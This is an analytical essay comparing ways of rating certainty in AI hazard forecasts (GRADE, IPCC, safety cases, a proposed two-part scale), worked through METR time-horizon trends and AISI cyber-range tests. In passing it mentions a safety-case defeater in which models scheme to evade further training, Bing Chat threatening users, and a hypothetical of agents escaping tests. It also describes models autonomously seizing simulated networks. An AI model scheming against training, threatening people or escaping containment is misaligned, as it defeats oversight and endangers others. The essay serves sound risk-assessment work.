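Analysts can also give a range of probabilities. If they say a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, they consider this at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

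Wilson and colleagues found that evaluations of AI hiring tools rarely express uncertainty. Of 21 common measures of fairness, 20 describe how severe the unfairness is and only one is a probability. In 21 of 28 sets of published results, researchers gave single figures without saying how much they might vary.

They then re-analysed an earlier experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. For one model, they compared how often it put white men and Black men among the top 50 candidates. They divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, so a result of 1 means the two rates were equal.

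The average was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.768. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as discrimination, and by that rule the model discriminated in 55.4% of cases. With a threshold of 0.666, based on statistical significance, the figure was 20.7%. After allowing for chance, Wilson and colleagues put the probability of harm between 19.67% and 56.70%. They rated their knowledge weak because the experiment simplified real hiring, for instance by having no person review the rankings.

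The extra judgement is useful because a reader who saw only the narrow interval around the average would be much too confident. With so much data, chance was a minor source of uncertainty, but nobody knew how well the experiment represented real employers.

The wide range of probabilities is less helpful, because most of its width comes from the choice between two definitions of discrimination. GRADE raters would state a separate target claim for each definition and could give each a fairly precise estimate. Wilson and colleagues also summarize the result as "very high risk", based on moderate harm and high uncertainty. Someone who saw only that label could not tell how much of it came from evidence of harm and how much from uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the report card on which the label appears.

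To rate the working-month claim this way, an analyst needs a probability. Time horizons would have to double 3.8 times in a year to grow from 12 to 167 hours. Suppose they grow at a constant rate, and the starting value is as uncertain as METR's interval for the previous Claude Opus model suggests. The probability of passing 167 hours is then:

P = Φ((365/D − 3.8) / 0.61)

*D* is the doubling time in days, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The 0.61 is the standard deviation of the error in the starting value, measured in doublings. The result is about 69% for METR's fastest trend (89 days), 5% for the middle one (131 days) and less than 0.1% for the slowest (196 days).

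An analyst who considered the three trends equally plausible would average their probabilities to get 25% and report "25%, weak knowledge". On the IPCC's scale, 25% is "unlikely", but the evidence is too poor for IPCC authors to use the term.

Rating the strength of knowledge behind forecasts can distinguish ones that GRADE rates the same. Even the slowest trend would take AI time horizons past a working month well before 2036. An analyst could give a high probability to the forecast that they will pass that mark by 2036 and still call the knowledge behind it weak, because growth may not continue.

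The probability still depends on an arbitrary choice to weight the three trends equally. An analyst who gave half the weight to the fastest trend would get 36% instead of 25%. Readers can tell from the label "weak" that they shouldn't rely on either figure, but not which one is better.

Coarse bands are another way to avoid false precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used in nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions. These bands suit a rare accident whose probability might be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. They would be too coarse for the working-month claim, where the difference between 25% and 69% could change a decision.

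### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to express confidence in such an argument. It applies Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a hypothetical safety case for the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

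They focused on one part, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on three sub-claims: that the developer would detect the attack within one day, then revise the safety case within five days, then switch off the system within one day. It also depends on side-claims, such as that no time is lost between these steps.

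Reviewers then search for "defeaters", which are reasons to think a claim is false, to doubt the evidence for it, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. For example, executives under pressure to keep the system running might ignore the shutdown procedure. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Developers may accept minor remaining doubts, but only after assessing the risk.

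Barrett and colleagues also assigned a probability to each of the seven elements in this part of the argument. The values, between 60% and 90%, were purely illustrative. If the elements are independent, the confidence in the whole is their product:

0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.17

A more cautious method subtracts the total doubt from 1, where the doubt about each element is 1 minus its probability. This gives a lower limit that holds even if the elements are related. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the limit falls below zero and counts as zero.

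Each of the seven elements would need about 99.3% confidence for confidence in the whole to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues expect reaching this level to be extremely difficult, especially for claims about how people will behave in the future. A full safety case has many more elements. Confidence in the whole would be only about 70% with 50 independent elements at 99.3% each.

This arithmetic can penalize honesty. Each uncertain element that developers add lowers the product, so a developer who overlooks a weakness may get a higher figure than one who includes it. The product is also misleading if the elements share a cause, as when the same small team handles both detection and shutdown. Independent arguments for the same claim could raise confidence, but the calculation assumes that every element is necessary.

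Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute totals and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues agree, and cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities for the defeaters using a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of a small OpenAI language model, each told to play a role such as an economist or a futurist. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that models might scheme to get around further training, was 19%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

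Repeatability helps an outside reviewer check the process, but it does not make the estimates accurate. All 50 "experts" had the same training, so they could agree because they share an error. Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. In well-calibrated forecasts, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But the Metaculus questions had known answers, unlike questions about a future AI system.

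Assurance 2.0 also measures how much the evidence has changed someone's confidence in a claim. One measure is P(C|E) − P(C), the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence minus the probability before. Suppose a test raises confidence that a model can't carry out an attack from 90% to 92%. The final figure is high, but the test contributed little to it. GRADE raters do not state what they believed beforehand, so their ratings cannot show how much the evidence changed their confidence.

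The hardest problem Barrett and colleagues found was unforeseen harms. The safety case relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, but nobody can be sure the monitoring would recognize an attack of unknown form. Developers must then assess the risk from this uncertainty without knowing what the attack would be.

A safety case for the time-horizon forecast would probably argue the opposite claim, that no model will pass 167 hours by February 2027, which a developer might use to justify delaying stronger safeguards. The argument would need the starting value to be no higher than 12 hours and every later doubling to take longer than 96 days. METR's 89-day doubling trend is a defeater for the growth assumption, and the possibility that Opus 4.6 started as high as 28 hours is a defeater for the assumption about the starting value.

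Nobody has resolved either doubt, so the claim is unsupported. The original claim, that some model *will* pass 167 hours, is also unsupported, because the slower trends count against it. If METR settled the starting value, reviewers could remove one of the doubts, but the GRADE rating would stay the same.

### Four ratings of the same forecast

| Method | Output for the working-month claim | What it adds to GRADE | What it leaves open |
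|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Very low certainty | | How likely the claim is, and which weakness matters most |
| IPCC guidance | Limited evidence, low agreement | Rates evidence and agreement separately; restricts the use of probabilities | Whether experts who agree have independent reasons |
| Strength of knowledge | 25%, weak knowledge | Gives a probability with a warning about its basis | How to choose the probability |
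| Safety case | Unsupported, with two unresolved doubts | Shows which parts of the argument need better evidence | How to combine the doubts, and what to do about unforeseen ones |

These outputs are compatible, but they could lead to different decisions. An official who saw only "unsupported" might ignore the forecast, while one who saw only "25%" might start preparing for the predicted event but trust the number too much. Both would make better decisions if they saw the probability and the list of doubts together.

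## Does a very low rating mean a hazard can be set aside?

Under GRADE, the evidence for an AI hazard can have "very low" certainty whether the hazard is likely or unlikely, but an official might take the rating to mean that the hazard is unlikely. Forecasts about future AI often get this rating because they rely on measurements of earlier systems.

### Why "very low" sounds like "probably false"

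GRADE raters give a very low rating when they don't know what to expect. In ordinary speech, by contrast, someone with very low confidence that a train will be on time expects it to be late. *Guidelines development protocol and findings*, an Australian guideline on foot disease in people with diabetes, explains "very low" as very limited confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate. The true effect may therefore be smaller or larger than the estimate, and a hazard with a very low rating could turn out worse than expected.

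Even guideline developers can misread a very low rating. *Guideline for the diagnosis and treatment of incomplete Kawasaki disease in children*, a Chinese guideline on a childhood disease of the blood vessels, defines "very low" as meaning that the actual value "differs significantly from the estimated value". This may only be a loose translation, but it says the estimate is wrong, when a very low rating only expresses doubt about it.

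Reading "very low" as "probably false" also leads to a contradiction. The evidence is very weak for the claim that some AI model will have a time horizon above a working month by February 2027, and just as weak for the claim that none will. The two claims can't both be probably false, because one of them must be true.

Two weakly supported claims about hormone replacement therapy turned out differently. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) recall in *GRADE guidelines* that observational studies in the 1990s suggested that the therapy greatly reduced the risk of heart disease after menopause. Equally weak evidence suggested that it increased the risk of breast cancer. Randomized trials later refuted the heart benefit, at least for women well past menopause, but confirmed the cancer risk. Anyone who had dismissed both claims because of their low ratings would have missed that risk.

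A very low rating also doesn't justify leaving a hazard alone, though readers may take it to mean that the evidence is too weak to act on. A WHO guideline, *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults*, uses GRADE's early definition, which ties quality to whether the estimates can support a decision. Leaving a hazard alone is itself a decision, and very weak evidence supports it no better than it supports taking action.

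### When weak evidence is enough for a strong recommendation

Under *Core GRADE 7*, panels normally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that people who are unsure about a treatment's benefits and harms can seldom be confident that one outweighs the other.

Andrews and colleagues accept five exceptions. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence showed that its recommendation was wrong.

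| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence that a treatment helps when life is at stake | Oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, for avian influenza | For the drug |
| Weak evidence of benefit, good evidence of harm or high cost | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Against the scans |
| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, good evidence that one does less harm | Drugs to clear a stomach infection, instead of radiotherapy or surgery, for an early lymphoma | For the less harmful option |
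| Good evidence that two options work equally well, weak evidence that one does more harm | ACE inhibitors, compared with other blood pressure drugs, in pregnancy | Against ACE inhibitors |
| Good evidence of a modest benefit, weak evidence of a possible catastrophe | Testosterone for men who have prostate cancer or may have it | Against testosterone |

In the testosterone example, good evidence shows that the hormone improves quality of life, bone density and muscle strength in men with symptoms of deficiency. Much weaker evidence links it to prostate cancer. A panel of endocrinologists still recommended strongly against it for men with prostate cancer, and for men with warning signs of the disease until doctors had investigated those signs. The panel acted without proof that testosterone was dangerous, but it limited its recommendation to the men who would be most at risk if it were.

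Gordon Guyatt later gave a company that makes software for writing guidelines a revised list of the exceptions. In this version, MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, certainty about the benefits is "immaterial" when the possible harm is catastrophic. A panel could therefore make a strong recommendation against an option even if its benefits are also uncertain, which would make the exception easier to apply to new AI systems.

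Two of the exceptions can lead to opposite advice about the same AI system. Suppose a panel is advising on the release of a powerful model. If it asks whether the developer should release the model, the case resembles the testosterone example, with fairly certain benefits and weak evidence of a catastrophe, so the panel recommends strongly against release. If it asks whether the developer should delay the release, the case resembles the whole-body scan, with an uncertain benefit and a certain downside, so the panel recommends strongly against delay.

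Guyatt's list includes the value judgment behind each exception, and these judgments explain the conflict. Panels that reject a treatment with uncertain benefits and certain harms give much more weight to the harms they are sure of. When the reason for rejecting a treatment is a possible catastrophe, panels place a high value on avoiding a harm that may not exist. A panel on AI would have to choose between these values, since a certainty rating doesn't determine which one to prefer.

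### How often WHO panels did this

Paul Alexander and his colleagues examined how often WHO panels made strong recommendations on weak evidence. Their first study, *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014), covers guidelines from 2007 to 2012. The 43 guidelines that graded both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendations contained 289 strong recommendations. Of these, 160 (55%) rested on weak evidence, with 95 rated low certainty and 65 very low.

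In a second study, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues checked whether the 160 recommendations fitted the accepted exceptions. Only 25 (16%) did. For another 33, the panels should have rated the evidence as moderate or high certainty. A further 29 were statements of good practice, and 73 (46%) should have been conditional. The panels had given some rationale for 132 of the 160, including many that departed from GRADE's guidance.

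In *Clinical practice and public health guidelines*, Alexander (2015) reports interviews about why this happened. Some panel members doubted that conditional recommendations were worth making. Others cited politics, funding or long-standing practice, and some were confident of a benefit even though they had rated the evidence low. GRADE specialists who had worked with the panels also mentioned conflicts of interest.

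Irish guidelines fitted the exceptions more often than WHO's did. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) had weak evidence or no studies behind them. Of the 78 with at least some evidence, a little over 70% fitted an exception, usually the one for life-threatening situations. Half of the guidelines concerned emergencies, which probably explains much of the difference from WHO. But no guideline named the exception it relied on. Chong and colleagues assigned the exceptions afterwards, and more sceptical researchers might have accepted fewer. Chong and colleagues placed none of the recommendations under the exception for possible catastrophic harm.

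A panel on AI hazards would face similar pressures. Its members might fear that governments would ignore conditional advice, and they could describe many of the hazards as potentially catastrophic. If they did not have to defend that description, use of the exception could become routine.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People who argue about AI regulation rarely mention GRADE, but they disagree about whether a hazard can be set aside when the evidence for it is weak. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models.

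Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to obtain. Companies control much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. A government that waits for such information before regulating may wait indefinitely, because companies have little reason to release it unless the law requires them to.

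Casper and colleagues also warn that a good record can mislead when failures are rare. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the formula for zero events, nine successes were compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, even if the launches were independent and equally risky.

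Casper and colleagues argue from history that industries have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that made a similar case against action on climate change. The examples show that a demand for evidence can serve an industry's interests, but not how often such demands are mistaken, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real.

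Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one, but they consider it a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

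They propose 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They consider the cost of registration "practically negligible". Independent risk assessments would cost more, but they point out that major developers have already publicly committed to assessing risks.

One article that Casper and colleagues criticize, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They complain that its proposals were too vague and that five of its authors had not disclosed their links to AI companies. Those links are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

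The two groups now sound more alike. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should be based on scientific evidence and should also help produce it. They want policymakers to look for ways to speed up research when experts disagree about a risk. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers should help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

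Both groups therefore support rules that would produce better evidence. They may still disagree about burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model, when the evidence remains weak and the harm might come before the research is finished.

### The cost of acting on weak evidence

Precautions can also do harm. In the 1990s many doctors encouraged women to take hormones, partly for the supposed benefit to the heart, which exposed them to a higher risk of breast cancer. Whole-body scans produce false alarms that cause anxiety and can lead to invasive tests. A filter that stops an AI model from answering dangerous biology questions may block legitimate medical research.

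Casper and colleagues quote a more basic objection from *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them, and they conclude that policymakers should not act on such speculative estimates.

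If a conceivable catastrophe were enough to justify a precaution, people could justify almost anything, including both delaying AI and refusing to delay it, since a delay might postpone a cure for a deadly disease or give a hostile government time to take the lead. The testosterone recommendation had a firmer basis because the panel had some evidence, though weak, that linked the hormone to a particular harm in an identifiable group of men.

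### Two hazards with equally weak evidence

Two hazards can have the same certainty rating but call for different decisions. As a simplified example, suppose a government is worried that AI agents will escape from a company's tests and damage other firms' systems, and that criminals will use AI for a new kind of fraud. Forecasters put the chance of each within a year at between 1% and 30%, and the evidence for both is of very low certainty. A precaution is available that would halve the chance of each.

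A precaution is worth its cost on average if the chance of harm is above:

p = C / (r × L)

Here *C* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, and *r* is the share of the risk that the precaution removes. All the figures are invented:

| | Escape from tests | New kind of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the evidence | Very low | Very low |
| Forecast chance within a year | 1–30% | 1–30% |
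| Loss if it happens | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Precaution | Isolate the test computers | Delay a model's release |
| Cost of the precaution | $10 million | $60 million |
| Share of the risk removed | Half | Half |
| Precaution pays if the chance is above | 0.2% | 60% |

The government should isolate the test computers, because even the lowest forecast is five times the break-even chance. It should not delay the model to prevent the fraud, because the highest forecast is only half the break-even chance. The evidence is very weak, so either range could be wrong, but only a large error would change either decision.

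The quality of the evidence matters more when the break-even chance lies inside the range of forecasts. If isolating the test computers cost $1 billion, the precaution would be worth its cost only if the chance of an escape were above 20%. Suppose the true chance is either 1% or 30%, and the government considers these equally likely. The average is 15.5%, so the government would not pay for the precaution.

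If a study could reveal the true chance of an escape before one happened, the government would have a 50% chance of learning that the true chance was 30%. In that case, the precaution would prevent an average loss of $1.5 billion, which is $500 million more than it cost. The study would therefore be worth up to $250 million, even though the government would not take the precaution without it.

Certainty ratings can thus help a government decide which research to fund, but not how much loss to accept. The government would also need evidence that its precautions halve the risk, and GRADE can rate that kind of claim.

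The calculation becomes much less reliable when the possible loss is enormous. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a $10 billion precaution that halved the risk would be worth its price if the chance of catastrophe was above one in 5,000. Very weak evidence can't show whether the chance is one in 500 or one in 50,000, so the decision would depend on a number nobody can estimate. A small side effect could also cancel the benefit. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000 and the precaution added a one in 2,000 chance of another catastrophe of the same size, the government would have spent $10 billion without reducing the total risk.

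## What would a certainty scale for AI hazards need?

No published scale does everything needed to rate claims about AI hazards. The scale proposed below is new and untested, but most of its parts come from existing methods. Thresholds come from GRADE, the check on construct validity comes from Salaudeen and colleagues, and the separation of likelihood from certainty comes from the IPCC.

The worked example is a forecast that AI agents will complete cyberattack tasks lasting several days, without human help, by the end of 2027. Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The ratings are illustrative, and other raters could reasonably disagree with them.

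### Writing the claim

Raters can't assess a claim unless they know what would make it true, and this is hard to specify. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, one way for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Raters could still disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be.

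AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a more exact example. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's. This claim specifies the system, its budget, the success rate, and the length and kind of task, but a claim about the future also needs a date.

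The claim "AI agents will complete multi-day cyber tasks unaided by the end of 2027" leaves out most of these details, and on one reading it came true in 2026. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and one of these, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network. Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete it, or two and a half working days, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network was small and weakly defended, so someone worried about well-run companies would need results from a harder test.

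A more useful target claim is that by 31 December 2027 at least one AI model will be able to take administrative control of a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. The other conditions are:

- The model works without human help, and testers have switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks.
- It starts inside the network but has no login credentials.
- A skilled person would need at least 16 hours to do the same.
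- The network's builders have not planted a way in.
- A security team responds to the attack as it happens.

To settle the claim, an outside tester must run at least ten attempts on each of two such networks. If nobody does so by the deadline, the claim is unresolved, not false.

### Different rules for different claims

Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to apply a uniform standard of evidence to risks with different structures. They argue that loss of control may look less well supported than simpler risks even when the danger is comparable. Similarly, raters using the proposed scale would begin by deciding what kind of claim they have:

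| Kind of claim | What raters check |
|---|---|
| Measured effect on people | Use GRADE, unchanged |
| Something can happen | Whether the event was real and the system did it unaided; one case is enough |
| A system cannot do something | How hard the testers tried, and how high the true success rate could still be |
| How often something happens | The confidence interval, the mix of models, and whether the runs were independent |
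| Score on a capability test | Leaked answers, faulty tasks and construct validity |
| A trend will continue | Whether the answer changes with the period chosen or when one model is left out |
| Systems or conditions nobody has tested | The measurements, and separately the step from them to the claim |

The rule for "cannot" claims needs to be strict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, but the company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished. Someone who concluded from Sol's failures that AI could not solve Zero Energy would soon have been wrong.

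AISI's record also shows why a well-measured trend needs a separate judgement about the future. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Yet the next two models AISI reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend.

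### Two ratings and six levels

Brozek and colleagues separate uncertainty about a mathematical model's inputs from uncertainty about the model itself, and criticize earlier guidance for not clearly distinguishing sources of uncertainty. The proposed scale makes a similar division, with a *measurement rating* for what testers established about the systems they tested under the test conditions, and a *step rating* for how far the target claim goes beyond those results.

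The step rating is close to GRADE's indirectness. Brozek and colleagues point out that other fields call this applicability, generalizability, relevance or external validity. Rating the step separately lets readers see when the measurements have improved, even if the claim is still far from anything measured. For example, the measurements would improve if METR timed people on all its long tasks.

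Both ratings use the same six levels:

| Level | Levels lost | Nearest GRADE level |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | High |
| Fair | 1 | Moderate |
| Limited | 2 | Low |
| Thin | 3 | Very low |
| Very thin | 4 | Very low |
| Conjectural | 5 or more | Very low |

Both ratings start at strong. Raters take off one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, as in GRADE, but they keep counting after they have taken off three levels. The labels describe the amount of evidence, so readers are less likely to take a low rating to mean "probably false".

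For the measurement rating, raters consider bias, imprecision, inconsistency, selective reporting and construct validity, using the questions set out earlier for capability tests. The rating starts at the highest level, so no factor can raise it.

For the step rating, raters list each difference between the test and the target claim. They lower the rating for a difference only if it could move the result across the threshold. GRADE raters usually take off no more than two levels in total for indirectness, but here raters can take off up to two for each difference. They take off a further level if a forecast extends a trend further into the future than the measurements go into the past. METR's measurements began in 2019, so a ten-year forecast based on them would lose that level, but a one-year forecast would not.

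When two claims predict that some model will pass the same test by different deadlines, raters must also check that the claim with the later deadline rates at least as high as the other.

Six levels may suggest more precision than raters can achieve. The raters in the study by Uuk and colleagues had only three marks, and they still showed little sign of being able to tell better studies from worse ones. Counting deductions makes the reasons for a rating easier to inspect, but each deduction is still a judgement. If raters can't reliably tell "thin" from "very thin", the two levels should be merged. The scale has no decimal scores, and raters do not add the two ratings together. Anyone who needs a single word can use the weaker rating, just as the weakest important input caps a rating under GRADE's guidance on models.

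### Rating the measurements

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route for an attacker.

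To succeed, a model had to recover the password hash of the research network's chief administrator, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can sometimes use in its place. The models received this goal and no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended the twelfth.

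Imprecision gives no reason to lower the measurement rating. The formula for zero events, applied to failures, gives the lowest true success rate, *p*, that remains reasonably compatible with 12 successes in 12 independent runs:

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The threshold in the claim is one half, and GPT-6.2 Astra is well above it. GPT-6 Astra is too, even if its interrupted run counts as a failure, which would make its result 11 out of 12, with a 95% interval from 65% to 99%.

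The set-up was less satisfactory. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine. This would be a very serious fault for a claim about breaking in from outside, but it matters less here because the target claim is about a model already inside the network. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Each of these weaknesses could have made the attack easier, so together they lower the certainty rating by one level.

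Other common faults of capability tests do not lower the rating:

- **Leaked answers:** The range was new and the models had no internet access, so they are unlikely to have memorized a solution and could not look one up.
- **Weak elicitation:** Better tools or a bigger budget could only have improved the result. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).
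- **Evaluation awareness:** Recognizing the test would not give a model the correct hash.
- **Construct validity:** The claim is about taking control of a network, and the administrator's hash gives that control. A claim about "hacking ability" in general would lose a level, since the goal was so narrow.
- **Selective reporting:** AISI published GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alongside the successes.

A second tester's results help check consistency. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

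These scores are far below 100%, but they measure a different outcome, so they do not contradict the result on Zero Energy. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. (Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels may be only a rough guide.)

The measurements lose one level in all and rate *fair*.

### Rating the step to the claim

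The target claim differs from AISI's test in several ways. The most obvious is that models will change by the end of 2027, but this doesn't lower certainty, because the claim requires only that *some* model can do the task. GPT-6.2 Astra would still count if nothing better appeared.

The length of the task is not a serious problem either. The 15.4 hours is the model's running time, so it does not show how long a person would need. But models have already completed The Last Ones, which takes people about 20 hours, and Zero Energy is harder.

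The choice of network lowers the certainty rating by one level. Twelve runs on one network show how reliably a model can beat that network. Another network might lack the weaknesses that the model exploited, and more runs on the first would not rule that out.

The largest difference is the security team. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Defenders would have many hours to notice a typical run, though GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. Two levels seem justified without a measurement of how much a security team would reduce the success rate.

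The step therefore loses three levels and rates *thin*.

### Likelihood and the completed form

Neither rating gives the probability that the claim is true, so the form has a separate entry for it. One rough method is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in *s* of *n* comparable cases, the rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next one as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

AISI's posts name three ranges (The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy), and models completed all of them in 2026. A forecaster who treated these as comparable cases would get 4/5, or 80%, from the rule. Another forecaster, who thought that a security team made the ranges irrelevant, would have no comparable cases and get 1/2, or 50%.

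The resulting estimate of 50% to 80% comes from two crude starting points and is not a confidence interval. Both *s* and *n* are open to dispute. AISI has built other hard cyber ranges, and any that models failed to complete would lower the 80%. The claim also requires success in half of all attempts, but Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in only 3 of 10. A panel of forecasters might produce a better estimate, but readers would still need to see how it reached its figure.

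| Entry | Cyber claim |
|---|---|
| Target claim | By 31 December 2027, at least one AI model can take control of a defended simulated company network in at least half of its attempts, under the conditions listed above |
| Kind of claim | Conditions nobody has tested |
| Main evidence | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Measurement rating | Fair: one level off for weaknesses in the set-up |
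| Step rating | Thin: one level off for relying on one network, two for the missing security team |
| Likelihood | 50–80% if someone runs the test; rough starting points only |
| Most useful new evidence | The same test with a security team |
| Leading models without outside tests | To be listed at each rating |
| Rated | December 2026 |
| Expires | June 2027, or when a tester publishes results from a defended range |

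### The same evidence under GRADE

A GRADE rater could start this evidence at high, as some reviews do for prognosis. Taking off one level for risk of bias and two for indirectness would make the rating very low. Applying both methods to related claims shows where they differ:

| Claim | GRADE | Measurements | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra can take over Zero Energy in at least half of its attempts | Moderate | Fair | No step |
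| By the end of 2027, some model can do the same on two other networks without a security team | Low | Fair | Fair |
| The target claim, with a security team | Very low | Fair | Thin |
| By the end of 2027, some model can break into most large companies with capable security teams, starting from outside | Very low | Fair | Conjectural |

GRADE separates the first three claims well, so its ratings would be enough for someone interested only in those. It gives the last two the same rating, although the claim about real companies goes much further beyond the evidence. That claim loses three levels for the different networks and the security team, one because the model must start outside, and one because real companies have cloud services and employees, which Zero Energy lacked.

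Suppose AISI ran its test with a security team and the models still succeeded. Under GRADE, certainty in the claim about large companies would remain very low, because the other differences would still justify taking off two levels for indirectness. On the proposed scale, the claim's step rating could improve from conjectural to thin.

Changing "most large companies" to "some companies" would also narrow the gap between the evidence and the claim. Help Net Security reports that Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, and that difference would not lower the certainty level of a claim about poorly protected companies.

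### When should a rating expire?

A rating of the simpler claim, about networks without a security team, would have gone out of date within months. In February 2026, a rater could have started from Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. By the end of 2027, that horizon would be about 14 hours, just short of two working days, if it doubled every 4.7 months, but less than three hours if it doubled every eight months.

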